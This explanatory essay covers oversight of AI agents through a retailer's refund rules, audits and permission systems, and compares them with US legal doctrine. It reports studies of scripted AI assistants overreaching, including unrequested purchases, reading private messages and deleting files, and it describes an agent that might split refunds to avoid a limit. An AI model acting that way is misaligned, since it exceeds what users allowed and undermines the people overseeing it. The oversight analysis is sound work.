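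The retailer's daily audit covers the rest, with a random 18 of the 920 automatic refunds. Suppose the clerk finds nothing wrong for 20 days, which makes 360 clean checks. The error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors. After n checks without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When 360 checks find no bad refunds, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of bad refunds is about 0.8%. If the true rate were higher, 360 checks would all come back clean less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same limit. Over those 20 days, 18,400 refunds ran automatically, so up to about 150 of them could have been bad even though the audit found none.

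One error in the 360 checks would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.3%, or some 240 refunds. According to Lonkar, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 checks with no errors. At 18 checks a day, that is about 166 days.

These figures hold only if the auditor spots every bad refund. If the auditor catches only 80%, the bound of 150 rises to about 190. The retailer can measure the auditor's catch rate by planting errors, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends for approval queues. The formula also treats each check as independent. Lonkar warns against assuming this for invoices from the same supplier, which tend to share errors, as could refunds on one faulty product.

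A random sample can also include too few cases from a small group. If 20 of the 920 automatic refunds each day are for gift cards, the audit will include only about eight of these in 20 days. If all eight are correct, the upper bound on the gift card error rate is still 31%. Auditing half of the gift card refunds instead would lower the bound to about 1.5% over the same period, if those checks also found no errors. The retailer would then need to give each gift card check less weight when estimating the error rate for all refunds, because gift cards would be overrepresented in the sample.

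### How long a faulty rule can run

The size of the audit also affects how long a faulty rule keeps causing errors. Suppose the refund rule counts the 30 days from delivery when the managers meant from purchase, and so mishandles 1% of automatic refunds, or about nine a day.

A day's audit of 18 refunds has about a 17% chance (1 − 0.99^18) of including at least one bad refund. On average, the audit takes six days to find one, by which time the retailer has paid about 55. About one time in 20, it takes more than 16 days, and the retailer pays roughly 150. Doubling the audit to 36 refunds a day would cut the average to just over three days and about 30 bad refunds, but would take a clerk another 72 minutes a day.

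An auditor who corrects one bad refund without asking why it happened leaves the faulty rule in place. Once someone has identified the cause, a repeated error is easier to correct than scattered ones. The retailer can find every other case by searching its records for refunds paid more than 30 days after purchase, but it can't find a tired clerk's mistakes this way because they have no such common feature.

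### Revising a rule

Prove AI says that firms usually define exceptions once, to suit the number of staff available at launch, and seldom revisit them. It bases this on its view of the finance industry and gives no count, but the risk is clear. The refund rule already has an owner and an end date, which works as a review date, but the owner also needs the power to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises companies to give someone the authority to stop or narrow an action before holding them accountable for it.

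Some changes should prompt a review before the scheduled date. Lonkar would treat a new model, prompt or threshold as a new version of the whole system and test it again. By that standard, the retailer should repeat its checks when the agent's supplier updates the model, even if the wording of the rule stays the same.

Managers can test a change on past cases with little effort. Suppose they want to raise the limit from $50 to $100. In the past three months, clerks reviewed 1,500 refunds between those amounts and refused 30, which averaged $75. If all the refusals were right, review saved $2,250 and cost $3,000, so raising the limit would save the retailer money. The managers don't need separate estimates of p and d, because the refusals already reflect both. They should choose the new limit using one set of cases and test it on another. Otherwise they may pick a limit that happens to suit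 the first set.

This test works because clerks had already decided all 1,500 cases. If the managers wanted to lower the limit to $25, they would have verdicts only for the few smaller refunds in the audit samples and would have to check more. Past cases also can't show how people or agents will react to a change. Customers who learn about a $100 limit might start claiming $99. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed their recorded runs, they had to assume that an earlier pause would not have changed the later actions.

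The retailer can catch some of these reactions by launching cautiously. Lonkar recommends starting in shadow mode, where the new version records what it would have done without affecting any payments. The retailer could then apply it to a small share of refunds and keep the old version ready to switch back to.

After a serious mistake, the owner may have to suspend the rule by changing "allow" to "ask". Suspending the whole refund rule would send another 920 refunds a day to the clerks. Even at one minute each, that is more than 15 hours of work, and the clerks would be busiest when the retailer most needed them to read carefully. It is usually better to suspend only the part that failed, such as refunds on gift cards, and let the rest continue under a larger audit. If the fault could be anywhere, the retailer can hold payments until it has enough reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent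 Systems* similarly recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers whenever a queue exceeds its reviewers' capacity.

### When the escalation rate falls

Suppose the share of refunds that go to clerks drops from 8% to 5% over six months. The agent may have become better at resolving awkward complaints without a person. But the rule may also be out of date, either because the retailer now sells cheaper products whose refunds all fall below $50 or because fraudsters have discovered that claims for $49 go through.

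Prove AI suggests several ways to tell these explanations apart. The retailer can compare the products, customers and amounts with those of six months earlier, and look at why the remaining cases escalate. If the business has changed but the same few conditions account for more and more of the escalations, the rule is probably catching less of what it should. This comparison takes little work, but it can't show how many bad refunds went through. A steady number of later corrections is weaker evidence, because some errors take months to surface. Many refund errors never will, since customers who receive money they weren't owed have little reason to complain.

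Experienced staff could provide stronger evidence by reworking a sample of the automatic refunds as if the rule had escalated them. The daily audit is too small to detect a modest change. If the error rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, 20 days of audits would find about two errors before the change and four after, which could easily be chance. Checking 3,000 refunds from each period would give a clearer answer, about 15 errors against 30, but would take 400 hours. Prove AI notes that such work is hard to defend in a budget because it uses the scarcest staff and usually finds almost nothing. The retailer could start with the refunds most likely to have changed, such as every claim between $45 and $50 in a single week.

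## Whether people who set rules in advance block more unwanted actions

In August 2026 Yan compared the two arrangements in an experiment with 113 US adults from outside the software industry. People who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who approved every action. Yan had preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before the main data collection.

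### A simulated day with an assistant

Each participant supervised a scripted AI assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some evening planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, with no label showing which were overreach.

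The participants worked under one of three designs:

- Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- Under automated review, a language model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight necessary actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the 44 people in this group.
- Under rule approval, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as searching the inbox, belonged to no category and ran automatically.

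Yan fixed each action's category by hand, so mistakes in automatic labelling played no part.

| Average result | Per-action approval | Automated review | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the rule group than in the per-action group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more of these actions per person went ahead. The rule group's share was also 14.5 points lower than the automated-review group's, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the per-action group did not block more unrequested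 actions by refusing everything.

The rules saved little work. Each rule user avoided roughly seven prompts, but five of those were for actions outside the four categories, which ran regardless of what the person chose. After adjustment, the rules saved 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Rule users spent about 31 seconds writing their rules, which they would not have to repeat every day, so a longer trial might find a clearer saving.

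### Rules that left the decision for later

The 35 rule users wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories, which meant 13 prompts in the day.

These participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were prompted about the other 199, and they approved 133 and refused 66. In all, 148 overreach actions ran, 90% of them right after a participant approved them at a prompt.

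An "ask" rule is per-action approval for one category, so it blocks nothing unless the person then refuses. This explains why the rules protected people no better than approving every action, but not why they did worse. If the rule users had approved each of the seven actions at the same rate as the per-action group, they would have approved about 81 of their 199 prompts, and their rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach overall, close to the per-action group's 59.6%. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from how people answered the prompts.

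More decisive rules about private information would have blocked more overreach. Both of the day's private-data actions were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything wanted. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. If everyone had, the rule group would have blocked about 54% of overreach. But participants wrote their rules before seeing any of the day's actions, so they couldn't know that both would be overreach.

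For the other categories, "ask" was a reasonable choice. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the unrequested purchases, and the "never" rules that people did write blocked 11 necessary actions. A per-purchase limit high enough to allow the $35 ride would also have allowed the two unrequested purchases, $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass. Yan suggests that people might be more willing to decide in advance if rules were narrower, based on a recipient or purpose as well as an amount, but the study didn't test such rules.

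People's earlier answers help explain the choice. Before the simulated day, every participant answered two example questions for each category. The two answers differed in 66 of the rule group's 140 pairs, and 53 of those pairs led to an "ask" rule. In another 52 pairs, both answers were "ask me first", and 51 of those led to "ask" rules. So about half of the "ask" rules came from people who wanted different answers for different cases, and most of the rest came from people who wanted to decide each time. In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% also refused to give blanket permission and preferred a request each time.

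### Why the rule group approved more

The rule group approved every kind of overreach more often than the other two groups did:

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
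| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

One possible reason is that a prompt looks safer to someone who has just written rules. They may assume that the action has already passed a check, although an "ask" rule checks only the action's category. The automated-review group also saw filtered prompts but approved far fewer of them. However, they had been told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which may have made each prompt look like a warning. The results fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because Yan did not ask people why they approved actions.

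The groups also differed in who saw each prompt. In the other two designs, everyone had to decide on all seven overreach actions. In the rule group, someone who chose "never" for private data got no prompt about it and would probably have refused one, so the people who did get the prompt tended to be more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if rule users had refused all 46 actions that their rules settled without a prompt, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. That is well above the per-action group's 40%, though the remaining lead over automated review is small for groups of this size.

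Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the rule group had fewer prompts than the per-action group. There is also little sign that writing rules gave people a false sense of control, since participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them.

Some of the overreach may have been welcome. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, for instance. But even excluding that call, approval rates were 61% in the rule group and 32% in the per-action group. Rule users also approved 24 of the 56 prompts they answered about actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have given in to a plausible request.

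An action counted as overreach if it was outside the task, whether or not the person objected to it. Yan also compared outcomes with participants' earlier answers, which is closer to measuring unwanted actions. Outcomes matched those answers about 75% of the time under per-action approval and 74% under automated review. The rule group was about three points below automated review, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that rule users let through more unrequested actions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they let through more unwanted ones.

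### How far the result carries

Recruitment is the most serious weakness in the comparison. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for the rule group only, because it was small. The later recruits didn't create the result, since the rule group in the original sample of 94 already blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the per-action group (interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the automated-review group.

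But only 16 of those 94 people were in the rule group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others, and Yan doesn't explain the imbalance. If everyone had an equal chance of being assigned each design, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 times. If more people quit when they had to write rules, for example, those who stayed may have differed from the other groups in ways that affected their approvals.

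The study has a single author and needs replication. Its analyses of rules and prompts were exploratory, so they are better for suggesting causes than for establishing them. The study received no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to an institutional board. Participants gave informed consent, the session took about 11 minutes, and the simulation put no real accounts, money or data at risk.

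An organisation would also use rules differently. A retailer's managers can look through past refunds before they write a rule, and its clerks answer the prompts. Yan's participants did both jobs, with no past cases to look at and only three possible answers for each broad category. The experiment is good evidence that giving people a set of rules to fill in doesn't protect them by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about a rule with tested thresholds that decides 92% of refunds without a prompt.

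### Turning one decision into a rule

When people save a rule while answering a real request, it is hard to know how far their answer extends to other situations. Phone researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents. *Android Permissions Remystified*, a 2015 field study by Wijesekera and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest, but Yan cites it, as do Salerno and colleagues, as evidence that people's permission choices depend on context. Someone who lets an app use their location for directions hasn't necessarily agreed to its use for advertising.

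In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's later choices from their earlier ones. They asked 205 participants to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tool. Participants could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or be asked again next time. They made about 45% of their answers permanent, whereas only 19% of the rules in Yan's study settled anything. The tasks were different, but people may find it easier to commit to an answer about one piece of data than about a whole category.

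How well one answer predicts a person's other answers depends on the subject. About 85% of participants gave the same yes or no to every request about entertainment or smart-home devices, compared with only 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. The prediction model matched a person's other choices 85.1% of the time when it had some of their past decisions to learn from, and 66.9% of the time when it had none.

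Software can correctly predict what someone would choose and still make a bad decision. Wu and colleagues sometimes had the assistant request data that the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and in 30% of cases they told the assistant to always share it. Software that learned perfectly from these answers would repeat the mistake. Approvals that people give out of fatigue would cause the same problem.

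A different approach lets the user choose how far an approval extends. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that records where an action's data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the action does to it. When an agent asks to search a file, the user can allow searches of that file only or of everything in its folder. Later searches within that limit run without a prompt, but ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to search elsewhere or delete something.

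Li and colleagues had 16 people try ConLeash and an ordinary permission prompt whose "always allow" option covered every use of a tool. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash then let 41.9% of tool calls run without asking. Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and ConLeash could enforce 45 of them. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

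These results support Yan's suggestion that people will decide more in advance if the rule is narrow enough, but they don't show that people then block more unwanted actions. In recordings of 50 real work sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 tool calls that went beyond what the user had already approved. The system would either stop these detected calls or show them to the user, who could still approve them, as most of Yan's rule users did. Li and colleagues also defined the limits of the user's approval themselves, in the same terms their system uses, so the test favours ConLeash over products built for a different purpose.

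The best way to reuse decisions may depend on the task. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested six permission assistants in three scenarios and found that none worked best in all of them. They used simulated users, who may not behave like real people. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan concludes from it that such a rule may suit the first case but not a later one.

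This makes it important that people can revise a saved rule. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents and found that the proposals largely overlooked revision. The commercial agents let users change permissions over time, but often made them choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could not inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode offered no way to approve such actions in advance.

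### A test inside an organisation

A retailer could test the question more directly by assigning its clerks at random to three groups, each handling a similar mix of refunds:

1. Clerks approve every refund.
2. A rule written by managers settles most refunds, and clerks decide the rest, knowing that the rule sent them.
3. The same rule applies, but the clerks' screen doesn't mention it.

Comparing the first two groups would show which arrangement stops more wrong refunds. The second and third groups would decide on the same kinds of refund, so comparing them would test whether people trust a request more because a rule sent it to them.

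The retailer would plant wrong refunds both within and outside the rule's limits, in the proportions that past audits have found among real errors. The rule sends refunds over $50 to a clerk and lets smaller ones through, so planting only large refunds would make it look better than it is, and planting only small ones would make it look worse.

The trial would need about 360 planted refunds in each group to distinguish a group that blocks 60% of wrong refunds from one that blocks 70% (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). At 10 a day in each group, this would take 36 working days. It would take longer in practice because one careless clerk can account for many of the mistakes, so the retailer would need enough clerks in each group to average this out.

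The retailer would also have to count the valid refunds that each group refused, and decide beforehand how many more of these refusals it would accept in return for better protection. Yan set no such margin, and so couldn't claim that the three designs were equally good at getting the necessary work done. Staff time should include time spent on setup, upkeep and audits.

If the second group stopped more wrong refunds without refusing too many valid ones, the retailer would have good reason to prefer the rule. If the second group did worse than the first group but the third group did not, the retailer could keep the rule and change what the clerks see on the screen.

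## How courts and agencies decide by general rule

Governments had to choose between general rules and individual decisions long before AI agents existed. A benefits agency, for example, can publish a table of who qualifies or hear evidence about each applicant. US law addresses in detail when a general rule is enough, when the person affected must get a hearing, and how thorough that hearing has to be.

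### Who gets a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* (Zoldan, 2023) explains that due process usually requires notice and a hearing, but that there is an exception for general rules that affect more than a few people. Lawyers trace the exception to two cases about property taxes in Denver.

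*Londoner v. Denver* (1908) arose after Denver paved a group of streets and divided the cost among local landowners. Some objected in writing that their shares didn't match the benefit to their land, but the city council set the charges without hearing them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the owners should have had a chance to argue their case, however briefly, before the charges became final. The city owed them a hearing on what each had to pay, but not on whether to pave the streets.

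In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. It upheld a state board's 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, although the board had not heard any of the owners. The Court reasoned that hearing everyone in the city would have been impracticable and that the owners had political power over the officials who made the rule. It distinguished the paving case because that case concerned a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

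A rule written in general terms can still decide a single case. Zoldan cites a 1990 case in which a county revised its zoning plan knowing that the change would stop one person's project. An appeals court held that this person was entitled to a hearing. Similarly, if a retailer's managers wrote a rule that blocked refunds to a single account, they would be deciding one customer's case.

Scholars disagree about why the law draws the line here. The administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis thought the line depended on the kind of fact in dispute. Officials don't need to hear from each owner to study whether valuations across Denver are too low, but whether new paving benefits a particular lot depends on facts its owner may know best. Zoldan finds this and the other standard explanations incomplete, and traces the distinction to an older legal doctrine against laws that arbitrarily favour one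 group over another.

Davis's distinction is still the more useful one for someone writing rules for an agent. The retailer's managers can decide in advance how long customers have to return a kettle, but not whether a particular kettle arrived broken.

### Answering a recurring question once

Many individual cases contain a general question. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an agency to answer such a question by rule and decide the rest of each case at a hearing.

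The case concerned federal disability benefits, which go to people who can't do their old job or any other job that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. In fiscal year 1981, people filed about 2.3 million claims, and more than 250,000 needed a hearing before an administrative law judge. Until 1978, a vocational expert usually testified at the hearing about what jobs the claimant could still do. Critics complained that these experts treated similar claimants differently.

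The government then published a table based on physical ability, age, education and work experience. A judge still had to hear evidence to place the claimant in the right categories. For many combinations of these factors, the table then determined whether enough suitable jobs existed.

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition, applied for disability benefits in 1979. The judge found that she was 52, had a limited education and a history of unskilled work, and could still do light work. The table classified people with those characteristics as "not disabled". An appeals court wanted the government to name specific jobs that Campbell could do. The Supreme Court disagreed because, although her abilities were particular to her, the number of jobs in the economy was the same for every claimant with her qualifications.

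Half an hour of expert testimony on that question at each of 250,000 hearings a year would have taken 125,000 hours annually. The table made this testimony unnecessary and the answers consistent. It couldn't correct a judge's mistake in categorizing someone, just as a refund rule can't correct a wrong purchase date in an order record.

Claimants could also present evidence that the table didn't describe them accurately, and the judge then had to consider their particular limitations. Judges were not to apply the age categories mechanically in borderline cases. The Court pointed out that two earlier decisions allowing agencies to rely on rules had involved similar opportunities to show that a rule shouldn't apply.

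The retailer's rule has such a route for late refunds, because a clerk considers any request made after 30 days. It has none for refunds above the purchase price, which the agent may never pay. If a leaking washing machine ruins a customer's floor, the retailer may owe more than the machine cost. The software can keep blocking the agent's payment, but the customer needs a way to reach someone who can pay the claim another way.

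### How much procedure a case deserves

A hearing can range from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out the test that US courts still use to decide how much is necessary. Justice Powell wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should generally consider:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much more procedure would help;
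3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of the extra procedure.

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stopped his benefits. He argued that the government owed him a hearing before the payments ended, not just afterwards.

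The Court ruled against him six to two. According to the legal information site FindLaw, the Court noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need. The decision to stop benefits was also based mainly on medical reports, which doctors can explain well enough in writing. Eldridge could see the evidence and reply to it before the payments stopped, and if he won at a later hearing, he would receive all the payments he had missed.

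But back pay doesn't always repair the damage. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that after the benefits stopped, the family lost their home to foreclosure and a creditor repossessed their furniture. Under the judgment, a late hearing is an adequate remedy because the money can be recovered, but a family may not be able to wait for it.

The Court also had to deal with a reversal rate that ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases one counted. The lower figure was the overall rate, which included decisions that people never asked to have reviewed. Neither figure is the true error rate, because nobody checked whether the unchallenged decisions were right.

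The three factors resemble those in the formula for deciding when a clerk should review a refund: the loss, the chances of making and catching an error, and the cost of review. But the test includes the loss to the person affected, which a company might leave out. Suppose an agent is about to refuse a $200 refund, has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a $2 review would catch 80% of its mistakes. If the retailer counts only the $30 it might lose by annoying the customer, the review is worth $1.20, less than it costs. If it counts the customer's $200, the review is worth $8. These invented numbers show why an agent's refusals may deserve more review than its company would choose to pay for.

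### Why frequent cases suit rules

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when someone decides exactly what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide this before anyone drives. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides afterward what was unreasonable. A rule usually takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to apply, both for the court and for drivers trying to work out what they may do.

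The choice therefore depends very much on how often a question comes up. Suppose an agency would spend $200,000 to study a solvent and write a rule on how to dispose of it. Under a standard, each court case would need $1,000 of expert evidence on the same chemistry. The rule costs less once there are more than 200 cases, and the saving grows if thousands of firms no longer need to pay for advice. But if the solvent is one of 500 that each cause a single dispute, writing 500 rules would be a waste. A standard suits rare or varied cases because nobody has to settle questions that may never come up.

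Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. The common criticism that rules are crude while standards are sensitive to circumstances may come from comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. A refund rule could set separate time limits for kettles, headphones and mattresses, while a clerk told to "be reasonable" might look only at the price. If a rule allows too many bad refunds, managers can make it more detailed without going back to approving each refund.

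A standard can also turn into a rule gradually. When a court explains how a standard applies to one set of facts, later courts can follow that explanation in similar cases instead of repeating the work. The retailer could use its clerks' decisions in the same way. After the clerks have decided 40 requests for a replacement and half the customer's money back, the managers would have enough examples to draft a rule for those requests, although they should check that the clerks decided carefully and not out of habit.

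Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law they can easily learn about in advance, so a clear rule can improve behaviour even where nobody enforces it. This applies less well to AI agents, which can read a thousand pages of rules quickly but may still not follow them. For agents, the main benefit of a clear rule is that software can check it each time.

### Patrols and fire alarms

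When officials work under general rules, someone has to check whether they follow them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress can do this. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself by examining a sample of an agency's work, such as through hearings and inspections. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and then responds to their complaints.

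McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols, in reply to other scholars who saw how little it patrolled and complained that it neglected oversight. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that trouble nobody and can miss violations outside its sample. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching and bear much of the cost. Their complaints can also show legislators what a vaguely worded law should have covered.

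Auditing a sample of refunds is police-patrol oversight, and a customer's complaint about a refused refund triggers fire-alarm oversight. A rule that sends refunds over $50 to a clerk is neither, because it selects them before anyone has found or reported a problem.

Alarms work only if someone notices the harm, knows whom to tell and has a reason to report it. A customer who doesn't receive a refund she is owed meets all three conditions, but one who receives too much has no reason to complain. The retailer can therefore rely on complaints to find many wrongful refusals but needs audits to find wrongful payments. If the agent sends customer records to the wrong supplier, the customers may never learn of it, so a patrol works better there too.

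### Wetland permits

Anyone who wants to fill a wetland protected by the US Clean Water Act needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers. The builder of a large project applies for an individual permit, and the Corps examines that project. For common, smaller projects, the Corps issues nationwide permits, which authorise a category of work in advance.

The Act allows these general permits only for similar activities that do minimal environmental harm, both separately and together. The combined harm matters because a thousand small driveways could destroy a large area. General permits last at most five years, and several of the main nationwide permits allow the loss of no more than half an acre of wetland. For some work, the builder must notify the Corps first and can usually proceed if it hasn't responded within 45 days. The Corps can also require an individual permit when a project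 that appears to qualify would do too much harm.

In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), Justice Scalia's plurality opinion quoted average costs for the two routes from a 2002 study by the economists David Sunding and David Zilberman:

| Route | Average time | Average cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual permit | 788 days | $271,596 |
| Nationwide permit | 313 days | $28,915 |

These figures leave out the cost of changing a project's design or making up for the damage. Applicants' costs were about 90% lower under the general rule, but at least part of that gap comes from the kinds of projects in each group. Large and difficult projects need individual permits, and a housing estate would have cost more to assess than a driveway under either system.

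Sunding and Zilberman also estimated how costs varied with the area affected. They put the cost of an individual application at $43,687 plus $11,797 an acre, and a nationwide one at $16,869 plus $9,285 an acre. At half an acre, that comes to about $49,600 and $21,500, so the individual permit costs a little over twice as much, rather than nine times as much. This comparison still doesn't account for every difference between projects of the same size, such as the presence of a rare species.

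Scalia presented these costs as evidence of a heavy burden on landowners, but Justice Stevens replied in dissent that permit costs were a small fraction of 1% of the $760 billion the country spent each year on construction and development. Neither point shows whether individual review is worth its cost, because that depends on how much damage it prevents compared with the general permit.

The nationwide route still took 313 days on average, even though the category had been approved in advance. Applicants had to show that their project qualified, and some had to notify the Corps and wait. A refund rule saves more time because software can check the amount, the card and the date within seconds. If the retailer added a condition such as "the customer's complaint is reasonable", much of that advantage would disappear.

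### Merger notification

The United States screens company mergers by size. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before completing a deal above a certain value, unless an exemption applies. The threshold rises or falls each year with the size of the economy, and in February 2023 it became $111.4 million. Some deals above the threshold also don't require notice if the companies are small enough.

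After notifying the agencies, the companies usually have to wait 30 days. Staff use this time to decide whether the merger might reduce competition. If they are concerned, they can issue a "second request", which demands far more documents and data and extends the wait. If they do nothing, the companies can go ahead.

In the 2023 fiscal year, the agencies received reports of 1,805 transactions and issued 37 second requests, or about 2%, according to their annual report. The same share of the retailer's 1,000 daily refunds would be 20. Officials also had a chance to examine the other 98% of filings before the mergers could proceed, whereas the retailer's small refunds run automatically. The waiting period is closer to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, at which the computer announces an action and proceeds unless a person stops it.

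The low rate also doesn't show that 98% of possible mergers are harmless. Companies pay lawyers to predict what the agencies will oppose, so the threat of an investigation may lead them to abandon or redesign a troubling deal before they file. The chance that a clerk will refuse a bad refund won't necessarily stop an AI agent from proposing it.

Companies responded strongly when the basic threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million in 2001. *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), by the economist Thomas Wollmann, compared deals that had just become exempt with those that still required notice. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. The agencies could still challenge exempt mergers, but they no longer received notice of them. Customers may react to a higher refund limit in the same way.

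The merger rules also let the agencies disregard a transaction's structure and look at its substance if the companies chose that structure to avoid notification. The retailer's limit on the running total won't catch every workaround either, so someone needs the authority to treat a pattern of refunds as evasion even when each refund meets the written conditions.

### What carries over to AI agents

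These examples support settling frequent, similar cases by rule. In each, the rule covers only questions that officials can answer in advance, and cases that don't fit can still be examined individually. The examples also show that individual examination needs its own staff and budget. An agency that cut its hearings to save money would lose the safeguard that helped persuade the Court to accept the disability table.

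The Constitution's due process clauses don't bind a private retailer, and the retailer owes its AI agent no hearing. The comparison with courts and agencies is still useful for the people the agent's actions affect, such as a customer who doesn't get a refund, and for managers who want to spend review time where it helps most.

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that government agencies could use machine learning in both rulemaking and individual decisions without breaking established legal principles, as long as they used it responsibly. They applied the three factors from Eldridge's case and reasoned that an accurate algorithm could do well on them, because it might reduce both errors and costs. For each use, the agency would have to gather evidence that the algorithm is accurate for the cases it will decide.

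Danielle Citron was more doubtful in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which Zoldan cites for the point that automated systems are hard to classify as either rulemaking or individual decisions. The law normally protects people either by letting the public participate when officials make a rule or by granting a hearing when they apply it. Citron argued that an automated system can bypass both protections. A programmer who translates a policy into code may change its meaning without any public process, and the software then applies the altered rule to thousands of people without giving them a hearing. In Colorado's benefits system, programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

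Citron was writing about conventional software, but her argument applies directly to rule approval. Managers may approve a rule in plain words while an engineer writes a different one in code. The managers need to test the code against real cases, including cases the rule should not cover, before they can say they approved what the agent is allowed to do.

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett questioned whether the choice between rules and standards will survive. They predicted that lawmakers would set a broad goal and machines would turn it into a precise instruction for each situation. For example, a driver might see a speed limit calculated for the current weather and traffic. This would combine the flexibility of a standard with the certainty of a rule.

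AI reviewers that judge an agent's actions against a written policy are an early version of this idea. Their results so far are mixed, and Claude Code's auto mode did worst on tasks where it was hard to tell what the user had permitted. A broad goal is hardest to turn into a precise instruction when the goal is unclear, and this is also when courts and agencies most often need individual judgement.

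### Where agents differ from citizens and companies

Legal rules usually rely on people wanting to avoid punishment. A company that completes a merger without the required notice risks heavy fines, and an official who ignores a rule can lose their job. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so a penalty has to fall on the organisation that uses or builds it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt compares AI agents with human agents such as employees. He doubts that the usual methods of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

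Software makes up for some of this. A law against overpaying refunds can only punish the person responsible, but a payment system can block the payment. That makes a rule for an agent stronger than most legal rules, as long as the agent can't reach the money some other way and the rule's author foresaw the harmful action.

Legal rules also depend on people understanding their purpose. A human clerk who sees four refunds of $45 on one order would probably realise that the $50 limit was meant to send such cases to a manager. Some clerks would exploit the gap instead, but they would do so knowingly, and their employer could hold them responsible. An AI agent may split the refund without intending to avoid the limit, and it may recognise the rule's purpose in one conversation but miss it in the next. The retailer therefore has to write more of that purpose into the rule, as conditions or totals,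 than it would for experienced staff.

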